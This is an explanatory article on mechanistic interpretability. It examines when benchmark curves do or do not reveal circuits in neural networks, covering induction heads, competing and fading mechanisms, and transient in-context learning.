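# Why benchmark curves can mislead about circuits: transient and competing mechanisms in neural network training

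## Circuits, benchmark curves and the claim that links them

A benchmark curve plots a neural network's score on a fixed set of test questions against training time or, in some studies, network size. A circuit is a set of components inside the network, and the connections between them, that carries out the computation for a given task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, often use benchmark curves as evidence about circuits because scoring a network is easier and faster than analyzing its components. They take a sudden rise in the score as a sign that a circuit has formed, and a plateau as a sign that it has settled. This inference holds in one well-studied case, the induction head, but it also fails in several known ways. Circuits can fade after they form, two mechanisms can produce the same answer or oppose each other,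 and components can change roles while the score stays the same.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each position in the text has its own vector, a long list of numbers that at first encodes only the token at that position. Each layer in turn adds to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

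Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from that position and every earlier one. It then copies in a blend of information from those positions, weighted towards the ones whose keys match the query. The MLP layer works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities.

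Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ (leaving out a normalisation step) as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP. Because this is a plain sum, a researcher can take out one term and see what changes. That is ablation: replace a head's output with zeros or with an average value, let the later layers compute from the altered sum, and compare the behaviour with that of the intact network. Ablation is the usual test of whether a component belongs to a circuit. A related word, mechanism, refers to the way the network computes an answer, whichever components happen to do it.

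Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the training loss. For a language model, this loss is higher when the network gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Scoring every checkpoint on the same test gives a benchmark curve. Measuring one component at every checkpoint, such as how strongly a head attends to a certain position, gives a curve for that component. The simplest argument that a circuit explains a jump in the benchmark curve starts by overlaying the two curves.

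### The induction circuit

A reader who spots the repetition in the sequence A B C A B will guess C next, without needing to know what A, B and C stand for. Two attention heads in different layers can carry out the same rule.

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position that holds C now also carries a trace of B.
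2. An induction head, in a later layer, produces a query at the final B that matches any position carrying a trace of B from the first step. The position of C matches, so the head copies C forward and raises its logit.

The first step has to come before the second because, until it happens, the position of C holds no information about B for the second head to match. A standard transformer with a single layer therefore cannot form this circuit, a prediction that experimenters can check.

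In large networks, researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour instead of reading this wiring directly from the weights. They usually feed the network a random string of tokens twice and look for heads that attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and raise its logit. Any head that does both counts as an induction head, but the test does not establish how the head is wired. The language model GPT-2, for instance, shows signs of a second mechanism for this behaviour, which uses position information.

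### The phase change

An Anthropic study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), made the link between curves and circuits persuasive. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model uses material in its input to answer without any change to its weights. Many studies measure this by putting worked examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, which was how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

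That difference stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) until roughly 2.5 billion tokens into training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly changed. For the small models they put the change at 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, had a bump there. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and very little in-context learning.

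Changes on single tokens were also consistent with this explanation. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the networks got much better during the window at finishing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far come before "Dursley". An induction head should produce that error, so the error is better evidence than a general improvement, which many other changes could have caused.

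Coincidence in time is still only correlation, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key at position $j$ with the key of the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that training sets for each head. This supplies the first step of the circuit for free. If induction heads drive the gain, one-layer models should now show it and two-layer models should show it earlier, and both things happened. Ablation added a second kind of causal evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads took away almost all in-context learning, from the start of the window to the end of training.

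The case is weaker for large models, as Olsson and colleagues stressed. They had no ablations for their full-scale models and at most 15 checkpoints for each, so two events that seem simultaneous may have happened at different times. The networks may have become able to combine heads across layers in general during that window, with induction heads as one result among several. Olsson and colleagues also warned that the mechanism could change after the window even if the score stayed flat. Later work gives this warning some support. It found that in-context learning can fade in small transformers, and that in language models a different kind of head, the function vector head, eventually contributes most to performance on prompts with examples.

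### When induction heads form

The 2022 study used one training run per model and left open why the change came when it did. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two settings chosen before training predict the moment: the batch size $B$ (sequences per weight update) and the context size $C$ (tokens per sequence). The number of training tokens at which induction heads appear is about

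$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}.$$

Predicted and observed values correlated at .986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size did not improve the prediction. The formula gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million for batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between studies, some of which saw the change as early as 64 million tokens. The heads developed more strongly, though not sooner, when pairs of tokens recurred more often in the training text. They never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

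Accuracy on the copying task rose slightly later than the heads' scores. A prediction counts as correct only when the right token ranks first among 50,257 candidates, so accuracy doesn't change when that token climbs from last place to second.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a simplified two-layer transformer to recall which label went with which item in a list. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training could change only 19 independent quantities in the weights. Three of them became large, and those three make up an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three change, the loss fell in almost the same way, if anything slightly sooner. In a network this small, the loss curve does track the circuit, because almost nothing else in the network affects the loss.

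The three quantities always grow in the same order, and the time until the head emerges rises with the square of the context length. In natural text, by contrast, induction heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer. This is probably because a longer stretch of English contains more repeated pairs and more predictions to learn from, while a longer list in the toy task adds wrong labels to choose among but still requires only one prediction. The link between the head and the drop in loss holds in both settings, but a rule for when the head emerges in one setting does not apply to the other.

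### Several skills in one loss curve

An induction head is a single mechanism associated with one conspicuous event on the curve. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that acquires several mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers on facts from finite groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, like adding hours on a clock. The symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next, so the network could not memorise what "d" stands for and had to infer it from the other facts in the input.

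The network can reach a correct answer on this task in more than one way. If the query is "dp =" and "dp = p" appears earlier, the network can copy it. If "dc = c" appears instead, then d is the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, so the answer must again be p. Todd and colleagues therefore built a separate test set for each mechanism, including the facts it needs and removing easier ways to get the answer. Test sets on which rival mechanisms perform differently are called diagnostic evaluations. The team ran them at every checkpoint, which gave one curve per skill to compare with the loss.

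The match was good, and the same sequence of stages recurred across training runs. Loss first dropped sharply when the network became able to predict the punctuation, "=" and ",". The network then learned which symbols belong to the same group and began to favour both symbols in the query as possible answers. Favouring those two symbols was enough to score about 50 per cent on the identity questions, so a middling score there reflected an incomplete mechanism. The next sharp drop coincided with copying, first of exact facts and then of facts with the order reversed. In the main four-layer model, Todd and colleagues traced copying to a single attention head by transplanting activations from one input to another; no other head had more than a small effect.

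After that, the circuits and curves correspond less closely. Identity recognition and cancellation (ruling out answers that other facts have already used up) improved steadily and in parallel. Todd and colleagues confirmed both mechanisms by intervening on the network, but someone looking for sudden drops in the loss curve would have missed them. Accuracy on queries that copying cannot answer rose abruptly during training, even though these two steadily improving mechanisms cover about two thirds of those queries. The head that copies also contributes to identity recognition by lowering the score of the identity element, so even a well-targeted ablation would affect both mechanisms.

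### The dispute over scoring metrics

The debate about abrupt benchmark curves mostly concerns jumps in performance as models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. For instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also cautioned that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the researcher's choice of metric. If a model gets each of five digits right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$, so a steady rise in $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 takes the score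 from 3 to 59 per cent. The same models improve smoothly under a metric that gives credit for each correct digit.

Metric choice explains some jumps but not others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, still began to rise sharply at a particular level of training loss when it was scored by the probability of the right answer. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for most of the grammatical rules studied, a continuous measure of preference for the correct sentence rose during the same part of training as accuracy, while the overall loss fell smoothly. Chance can also affect a curve's shape. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which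 training runs near the critical model size, differing only in their random seed, split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. A curve with one run per size can therefore look sharp or smooth by chance.

The metric dispute concerns the shape of the curve and, as Berti and colleagues point out, has little bearing on what a curve of any shape reveals about the inside of a network. A smooth curve can be the average of many abrupt changes. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), the loss curves for single tokens tend to drop within a short stretch, each at a different time, and their average is smooth. A sharp transition can also come from gradual changes, as it did with induction heads in controlled experiments cited by Barez and colleagues. Many heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour, and the transition appeared only in their combined effect.

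## What must hold for a curve to reveal a circuit

The inference from a rise and a plateau to a circuit that has formed and settled depends on three assumptions, which researchers rarely spell out:

1. Single source: one mechanism produces the behaviour that the test scores.
2. Persistence: once that mechanism has formed, it stays.
3. Tracking: the score moves when, and only when, that mechanism strengthens or weakens.

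Real networks violate each of these conditions. In grokking, a memorised solution and a general rule coexist in one network. In some small transformers, in-context learning fades while the training loss keeps falling. In some language models, the score on a task stays steady while the attention heads that perform it change.

Persistence matters even though a plateau already rules out a fading mechanism when one mechanism produces the behaviour and the score follows its strength exactly. Researchers usually analyse a network at one checkpoint, because the work is slow, and then rely on the curve to extend the finding to other checkpoints. This works only if the mechanism persists. Barez and colleagues attach the same limit to any claim about a network's internals, since an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may not hold at another.

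### Three histories of one score

A small model shows how the assumptions can fail without leaving a mark on the curve. Suppose a network has to choose between two labels for an item. Its margin on a prompt is the logit of the right label minus the logit of the wrong one, and it answers correctly when the margin is above zero. At checkpoint $t$, mechanism $i$ adds $c_i(t)$ to the margin. Prompts also differ from one another in ways that have nothing to do with the mechanisms, which the model treats as normal noise $\varepsilon$ with a standard deviation of 1:

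$$\text{margin} = \sum_i c_i(t) + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{accuracy}(t) = \Phi\Bigl(\sum_i c_i(t)\Bigr).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. When no mechanism works, the sum is 0 and the network scores $\Phi(0) = 0.50$, the same as guessing.

The network could find the label in two ways. It could copy the label beside the same item earlier in the prompt, or it could ignore the prompt and recall a label stored in its weights during training. Both methods give the right label on the ordinary test.

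In history A, only copying develops, and it contributes 0, 1 and 2 at three successive checkpoints. In history B, copying contributes 0, 1 and 0, while recall contributes 0, 0 and 2. The sums are the same, so both histories give accuracies of 0.50, 0.84 and 0.98. Someone who found copying at the middle checkpoint of history B would conclude from the later rise that copying had strengthened, when it had disappeared. Someone who studied only the last checkpoint would find recall and wrongly attribute the earlier rise to it too.

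A test can separate the two histories if its prompts put a label beside the item that contradicts the one from training, and the prompt's label counts as correct. Copying still helps, but recall now favours the wrong label, so its contribution changes sign. History A still ends at 0.98, whereas history B ends at $\Phi(-2) = 0.02$. At the middle checkpoint both histories score 0.84 on this test too, so running it only then would not distinguish them.

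Contributions can also be negative on the ordinary test. In history C, the network tends to repeat the last label in the prompt, and the test happens to put the wrong label last. This tendency contributes −0.5 throughout. Until copying forms, accuracy is $\Phi(-0.5) = 0.31$. Copying then contributes 1.5 and 2.5, which raises accuracy to the same 0.84 and 0.98 as before.

| History | Copying | Recall | Repeating the last label | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, diagnostic test |
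|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.84, 0.98 | 0.50, 0.84, 0.98 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.84, 0.98 | 0.50, 0.84, 0.02 |
| C | 0, 1.5, 2.5 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.31, 0.84, 0.98 | 0.31, 0.84, 0.98 |

The 0.31 is more informative than the other scores on the ordinary test. Chance is about 0.50, so a score well below that, on a large enough test, means something is pushing the network towards the wrong answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces a real dip of this kind to harmful copying that matures before the computation that suppresses it.

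Accuracy can fail to track a mechanism's strength even when there is only one mechanism. Raising its contribution from 0 to 1 adds 34 percentage points of accuracy, and going from 1 to 2 adds 14. Going from 3 to 4 adds only 0.13 points, less than one question on a test of 500, so a mechanism can keep growing for a long time while accuracy barely changes. Accuracy can also rise while the mechanism's strength stays the same. If the contribution stays at 1 but the noise falls by half, because the network has become more consistent from prompt to prompt, accuracy rises from 0.84 to 0.98.

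The same flattening distorts ablations scored by accuracy. In history C, removing the habit of repeating the last label raises accuracy by 19 points at the first checkpoint and by less than 2 at the last, although the habit is equally strong at both. The margin changes by 0.5 at both checkpoints, which is a good reason to report logit differences alongside accuracy.

### Do real contributions add up?

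The model's sum is based on the transformer's residual stream. The step from the final vector to the logits is close to linear, so each component's direct effect on a logit is roughly a separate term. These terms can be added together, but that does not guarantee that trained networks use several mechanisms for one answer.

Several mechanisms often contribute to the same answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studies how Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read the subject and promote things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others read the relation and promote countries in general, such as Italy and Spain. The model answers "Italy" because both groups promote it, and most of the mechanisms could not produce the answer alone. Some heads also promote irrelevant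 attributes, such as "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.

The contributions in the sum also depend on which wrong answer the researcher uses for comparison. Heads that promote all countries add a lot to the margin of Italy over Rome but very little to the margin of Italy over Spain. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier circuit study, in which a model had to predict whether John was buying flowers for Mary or for John. Comparing only those two names leaves out whatever led the model to predict a name at all.

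Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested additivity more directly. They gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts about facts that change over time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The year can affect the answer directly, when the last position in the prompt attends to it, or indirectly, through the words of the subject, which attend to it first. They let only chosen positions attend to the year, then measured the margin of the right club over one from another year. In three models, the gains from the direct and indirect routes, each measured alone, summed to within 5 per cent of the gain with both open. In the fourth, the sum fell 7 per cent short.

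When at least one route helped, both helped in 73 to 82 per cent of cases, so the single-source assumption is usually false on questions like these, even for a fully trained model. The result covers only one dataset, one prompt format and English, and the two routes are information paths that may share components. Together they account for only 69 to 90 per cent of the year's full effect, so some of that effect travels by other paths.

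There is also evidence for negative terms. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined why language models make mistakes when closing nested brackets. Some components reliably promote the right number of closing brackets and others are unreliable, and both contribute to the same logits. Errors occur when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the network lacks a sound mechanism.

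The terms in the sum have to be mechanisms, though, not single heads. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head acts through the induction head, so removing either one disables the circuit. Adding the two heads' ablation effects would count the same mechanism twice.

### Three senses of "the same circuit"

Persistence also depends on what would count as the same circuit at a later checkpoint. There are at least three candidates:

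- Same components: the same heads, MLP layers and connections do the work.
- Same algorithm: the network goes through the same steps, whichever components carry them out.
- Same input–output behaviour: the network gives the same answers on some stated set of inputs.

A benchmark measures only the last of these, and what it measures is relative to that benchmark. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an ability score by the sequence of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule together. Histories A and B behave the same way on the ordinary questions but in opposite ways on the diagnostic ones.

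A network can keep using the same algorithm even if all the components that implement it change. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so a transformer with three layers and one head in each has three possible pairs. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the starting weights influenced which pair formed the circuit, but large initial weights for a pair did not guarantee that it would. If one pair replaced another during training, the circuit would vanish in the sense of components but persist in the other two senses.

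Conversely, a component can remain while its algorithm changes. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that many function vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples define, start out as induction heads.

Whether an algorithm has changed can itself be a matter of dispute. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock face, and small networks learn to do it by placing the $n$ numbers around a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported two algorithms for the next step. The "clock" adds the angles of $a$ and $b$, which gives the angle of the answer. The "pizza" takes the midpoint of their two positions, $E_a$ and $E_b$:

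$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{\pi(a-b)}{n}\left(\cos\frac{\pi(a+b)}{n},\ \sin\frac{\pi(a+b)}{n}\right).$$

All pairs $(a, b)$ with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so later layers can work out the answer from that line. The signal is weak when $a$ and $b$ are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre. This probably helps explain why networks often run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

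McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number common to all the sets. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. If a network moved from clock to pizza during training, it would have changed its algorithm under the 2023 description but not under the 2025 one. Anyone who claims that a mechanism persisted therefore has to specify the level of description.

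It is hard to establish that two circuits have the same components, because the search for a circuit is noisy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task with words of differing frequency. A standard search program, which removes connections that hardly affect the output, returned 75 circuits. Circuits for rare words looked different from circuits for common ones, but repeating the search on words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

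Circuits extracted from two checkpoints may differ only because the search came out differently, so the difference needs to exceed what two searches of one checkpoint would produce. The method can detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another. In the six networks where ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, both the search and their tests of function detected the difference.

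### The single mechanism as the simpler hypothesis

A defender of the usual reading can accept all of this and still argue that a curve is probabilistic evidence. History B is possible, but that does not make it likely. A single mechanism that gets stronger explains the scores 0.50, 0.84 and 0.98 more simply than one that fades just as another takes over.

Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{one}\mid\text{curve})}{P(\text{several}\mid\text{curve})} = \frac{P(\text{curve}\mid\text{one})}{P(\text{curve}\mid\text{several})}\times\frac{P(\text{one})}{P(\text{several})}.$$

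Histories A and B, with their exact numbers, produce the same curve, so the curve cannot distinguish between them. But many histories involve several mechanisms, and some of those would have produced a visible dip. Suppose a single growing mechanism always produces a steady rise, while a change of mechanism produces one only a quarter of the time. A steady rise is then decent evidence for a single mechanism, because it multiplies the odds by four and turns even odds into a probability of 80 per cent.

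The figure of one quarter is the weak point. Training lowers the loss, which depends on the total margin and not on how mechanisms divide it, so training works against updates that would weaken copying before recall could replace it. Smooth handovers are therefore probably normal. If nine in ten handovers give a steady rise, the curve multiplies the odds of a single mechanism by only 1.1, which turns even odds into a probability of 53 per cent. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on how plausible a single mechanism was to begin with.

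Simplicity is an unreliable guide to which circuit a network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and then enumerated the possible explanations. They found 85 different subnetworks that reproduced the output perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per subnetwork as a set of logic gates. Preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow these to one. These were toy networks without attention, and the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, so large models may allow fewer explanations. Still, Méloux and colleagues had access to every weight, which provides far more information than a benchmark curve.

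The defence is strongest when the aim is only to predict scores on more questions of the same kind, which doesn't require distinguishing A from B. The distinction matters when the questions change, or when someone tries to remove the ability by editing the components that supposedly produce it.

### What knowledge of rival mechanisms changes

Finding a competing mechanism that can answer the same test questions undermines the usual reading of a benchmark curve more than any other discovery. Copying was such a mechanism in the algebra experiments of Todd and colleagues.

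Evidence that small changes in training alter the outcome also weakens the simplicity argument for a single mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as their width and attention strength varied. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports four regimes of behaviour, built on two distinct kinds of mechanism, in transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. One boundary between regimes depends on a race between subcircuits during training, and another on a limit to what the network can represent. A researcher who knows that a training run is near such a boundary should be less confident in a single mechanism than the simplicity argument suggests.

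We can still infer a circuit from a curve if other facts rule out the competing mechanisms. The architecture may make a mechanism impossible. For example, a standard one-layer transformer cannot implement the induction circuit. A mechanism may also be useless on the training data, as memorisation was in the algebra experiments because the symbols kept changing.

A diagnostic evaluation can do the same for a rival that remains possible. At the last checkpoint, the model answers a diagnostic question correctly with probability 0.98 under history A and 0.02 under history B. One correct answer multiplies the odds on A by about 43, far more than the whole benchmark curve could. This works only against the rival the tester had in mind, because a third mechanism might help on both kinds of question.

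Ablating a mechanism at every checkpoint can help detect competing mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Removing copying at the last checkpoint lowers accuracy from 0.98 to 0.50 in history A but changes nothing in history B, so the test reveals that something has replaced copying in B even if researchers don't know about recall. However, other heads can compensate for the ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which backup heads contributed more after researchers ablated an important head. A small drop in the score may therefore mean that the mechanism had already faded, or that it was active until the ablation and a backup then took over. Measuring the mechanism's contribution to the margin in the intact network can distinguish these cases. In history B, copying contributes 0 of a total margin of 2, so the whole margin must come from something else.

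## In-context learning that fades while the training loss keeps falling

In history B, recall replaced copying while the ordinary score kept rising. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic demonstration that something very similar can happen in small transformers, in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained networks on a task that could be solved either by reading the answer from the input or by recalling it from the weights. In-context learning developed, peaked and then faded, and the training loss kept falling throughout.

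### A task with two solutions

The task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. An input has eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network has to predict. Three of the eight images show the same character as the query, and another three show a second character, so the network can't succeed by giving the most common label. Every character keeps the same numerical label throughout training.

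The network can therefore find a matching image in the input and copy its label, which is in-context learning. It can also ignore the other images and recall the label that always goes with the query's character, which is in-weights learning. Both methods give the right answer on every training input, so you can't tell from training accuracy which one the network uses.

Singh and colleagues used two diagnostic evaluations instead. The in-context test shows the network two characters, four times each, and randomly relabels them 0 and 1 for every input. Only the logits of 0 and 1 count, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, and memorised labels don't help because training paired these characters with other labels. The in-weights test keeps the training labels but leaves the query's character out of the other eight images, so the network can't copy the answer from them. It has to choose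 among all the labels, and guessing would be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

The task and both tests come from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), a study of what kind of training data produces in-context learning. The paper found that in-context learning developed when inputs were "bursty", meaning that the query's character recurs within the input, as a name recurs within one news story. It also needed many characters, each of them rare.

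Chan and colleagues noted that some networks lost an early bias towards in-context learning. This happened when part of the training data was not bursty. The loss is easy to explain in that case, because the network has nothing to copy when an input has no match, and can lower its loss there only by memorising. When every input was bursty, they saw no fading in the 500,000 steps they ran.

Singh and colleagues repeated the all-bursty setting for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long. Their default network had 12 layers and a width of 64 (the length of its residual-stream vectors), and it had to learn 1,600 characters. With both random seeds, in-context accuracy peaked only after 500,000 steps and then fell, even though copying was enough to answer every training input. Meanwhile, accuracy on training inputs was 100 per cent, the training loss kept falling and the score on the in-weights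 test rose slowly.

Frequent repetition helps explain why memorising was possible. With 32 inputs per step, each character had served as the query about 10,000 times after 500,000 steps and about a million times after 50 million.

### What delays the fading

Singh and colleagues then varied the network, the data and the training method. In some runs they drew characters from a Zipf distribution, in which the character of rank $x$ appears with probability proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, so a few characters appeared far more often than the rest. All characters are equally common when $\alpha$ is 0, and natural language has an $\alpha$ close to 1. In other runs they added L2 regularisation, which penalises squared weights to keep them small, or applied weight decay, which also shrinks weights, to selected parts of the network.

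| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect on the peak; similar rate of fading |
| Greater width | Higher peak, slower fading |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower fading |
| More drawings per character (10, 15, 20) | Higher peak, faster fading |
| Zipf exponent 1 | Much later peak, slow fading |
| Zipf exponent 2 | Never developed |
| Moderate L2 penalty | No fading within the runs |
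| L2 penalty above 0.0001 | Fading returned, and memorisation never developed |
| Weight decay on attention layers only | Still faded |
| Weight decay on MLP layers only, or image encoder only | Less fading |

More data helped only if it was harder to memorise. The researchers compared 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each against 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each, so both networks trained on 256,000 images. In-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly in the network with more characters, perhaps because that network saw each character less often.

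Chan and colleagues had earlier reported that a Zipf exponent of 1 was a sweet spot, where one network recalled the labels of common characters and still learned new ones from the input. They measured both abilities between steps 400,000 and 500,000. In the longer runs of Singh and colleagues, in-context learning with the same exponent peaked later and declined more slowly, but it still declined, so the balance that Chan and colleagues saw was probably one stage in a slow transition.

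L2 regularisation was the only change that made in-context learning last, at least for as long as the team trained. But it also weakened memory, as accuracy on the in-weights test rose briefly and then fell back. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorising 1,600 labels does. The only way they found to get both abilities in one network was to stop training at the right time.

### Why the width experiments point to competition

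Singh and colleagues proposed that in-context learning fades because the two solutions compete for space in the residual stream, rather than simply because the network no longer needs it. Each residual stream vector in the default network has only 64 numbers, which limits how much information it can carry. If competition for this space causes the fading, in-context learning should fade less in wider networks, and it did.

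This alone is weak evidence, because width might just make a network better at in-context learning. To check, the team trained networks of different widths on inputs that only copying could solve, and others on inputs that only memory could solve. Greater width consistently improved memorising but gave no consistent benefit to copying. That effect alone should have helped memory take over sooner in wider networks. Instead, in-context learning lasted longer, as expected if the extra space reduced interference between copying and memory.

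The argument works by elimination and doesn't locate the interference within the network, but selective weight decay partly does. Applying weight decay to the attention layers, which do the copying, did not stop the fading. Applying it to the MLP layers or the image encoder reduced the fading, and earlier research had found that MLP layers store much of what a model memorises. The fading therefore depends on memorisation, although this result would also fit the simpler idea that copying lapses once the network has memorised the labels.

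Competing mechanisms can share parts of a circuit. In an extra test, Singh and colleagues placed the right label in the input beside the wrong image, and networks did better than when the label was absent. The networks were using the input to narrow down the options even while relying on memory. This was an early hint of the hybrid strategy that later work named context-constrained in-weights learning and found to share components with the copying circuit.

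### The same pattern in other networks

In-context learning also faded when Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five. It was harder to obtain than with drawings, and with one set of starting weights it never appeared. Whenever it did appear, it faded sooner than with drawings. Fading does not require an induction circuit either. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it across several artificial tasks, including one with a one-layer transformer in which induction heads never form.

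These studies infer the change of mechanism from the models' answers. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) examined the weights of a network with a single attention head followed by an MLP. Each input held 30 labelled points on a sphere and one unlabelled point. Each point's label was the class of the nearest of five hidden "class vectors". During training the researchers used only $m$ fixed sets of class vectors, which the network could memorise if $m$ was small. They tested in-context learning with new sets.

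With $m=2$, the network seemed to memorise immediately. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, in-context learning appeared and then faded. With 512 or more, in-context learning was much more persistent. In the run with 16 sets, accuracy on those sets kept improving after accuracy on new sets had begun to fall.

Dragutinović and colleagues had already worked out which weights would let the attention head solve the task from the input alone. With those weights, the scores for the five labels are

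$$c\sum_{i} a_i\, y_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\kappa\, x_i\cdot x_q}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa\, x_j\cdot x_q}},$$

where $x_q$ is the unlabelled point, $x_i$ is a labelled point and $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 in the place of its label. Each labelled point votes for its own label, and points near $x_q$ get more weight. The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly the weight drops with distance, and $c$ sets how confident the answer is. At the peak of in-context accuracy, the trained weights resembled this solution with some noise. By the end of training they no longer did.

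The comparison rules out the possibility that the score fell only because the MLP overrode an unchanged algorithm in the attention head. It is less informative about what replaced that algorithm, because the MLP makes the final weights hard to interpret.

Networks trained on real text can lose a narrower ability. A reader can tell that "wug" is an adjective in "the gluck is wug" without having seen either word. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) calls the equivalent skill in a model structural in-context learning. The researchers studied checkpoints of the MultiBERTs, a set of retrained copies of the language model BERT. At each checkpoint they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary sentences. They then tested it on sentences like "The dog is happy" with random vectors in place of "dog"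 and "happy". The probe's accuracy on these sentences rose early in training and fell to chance by the end.

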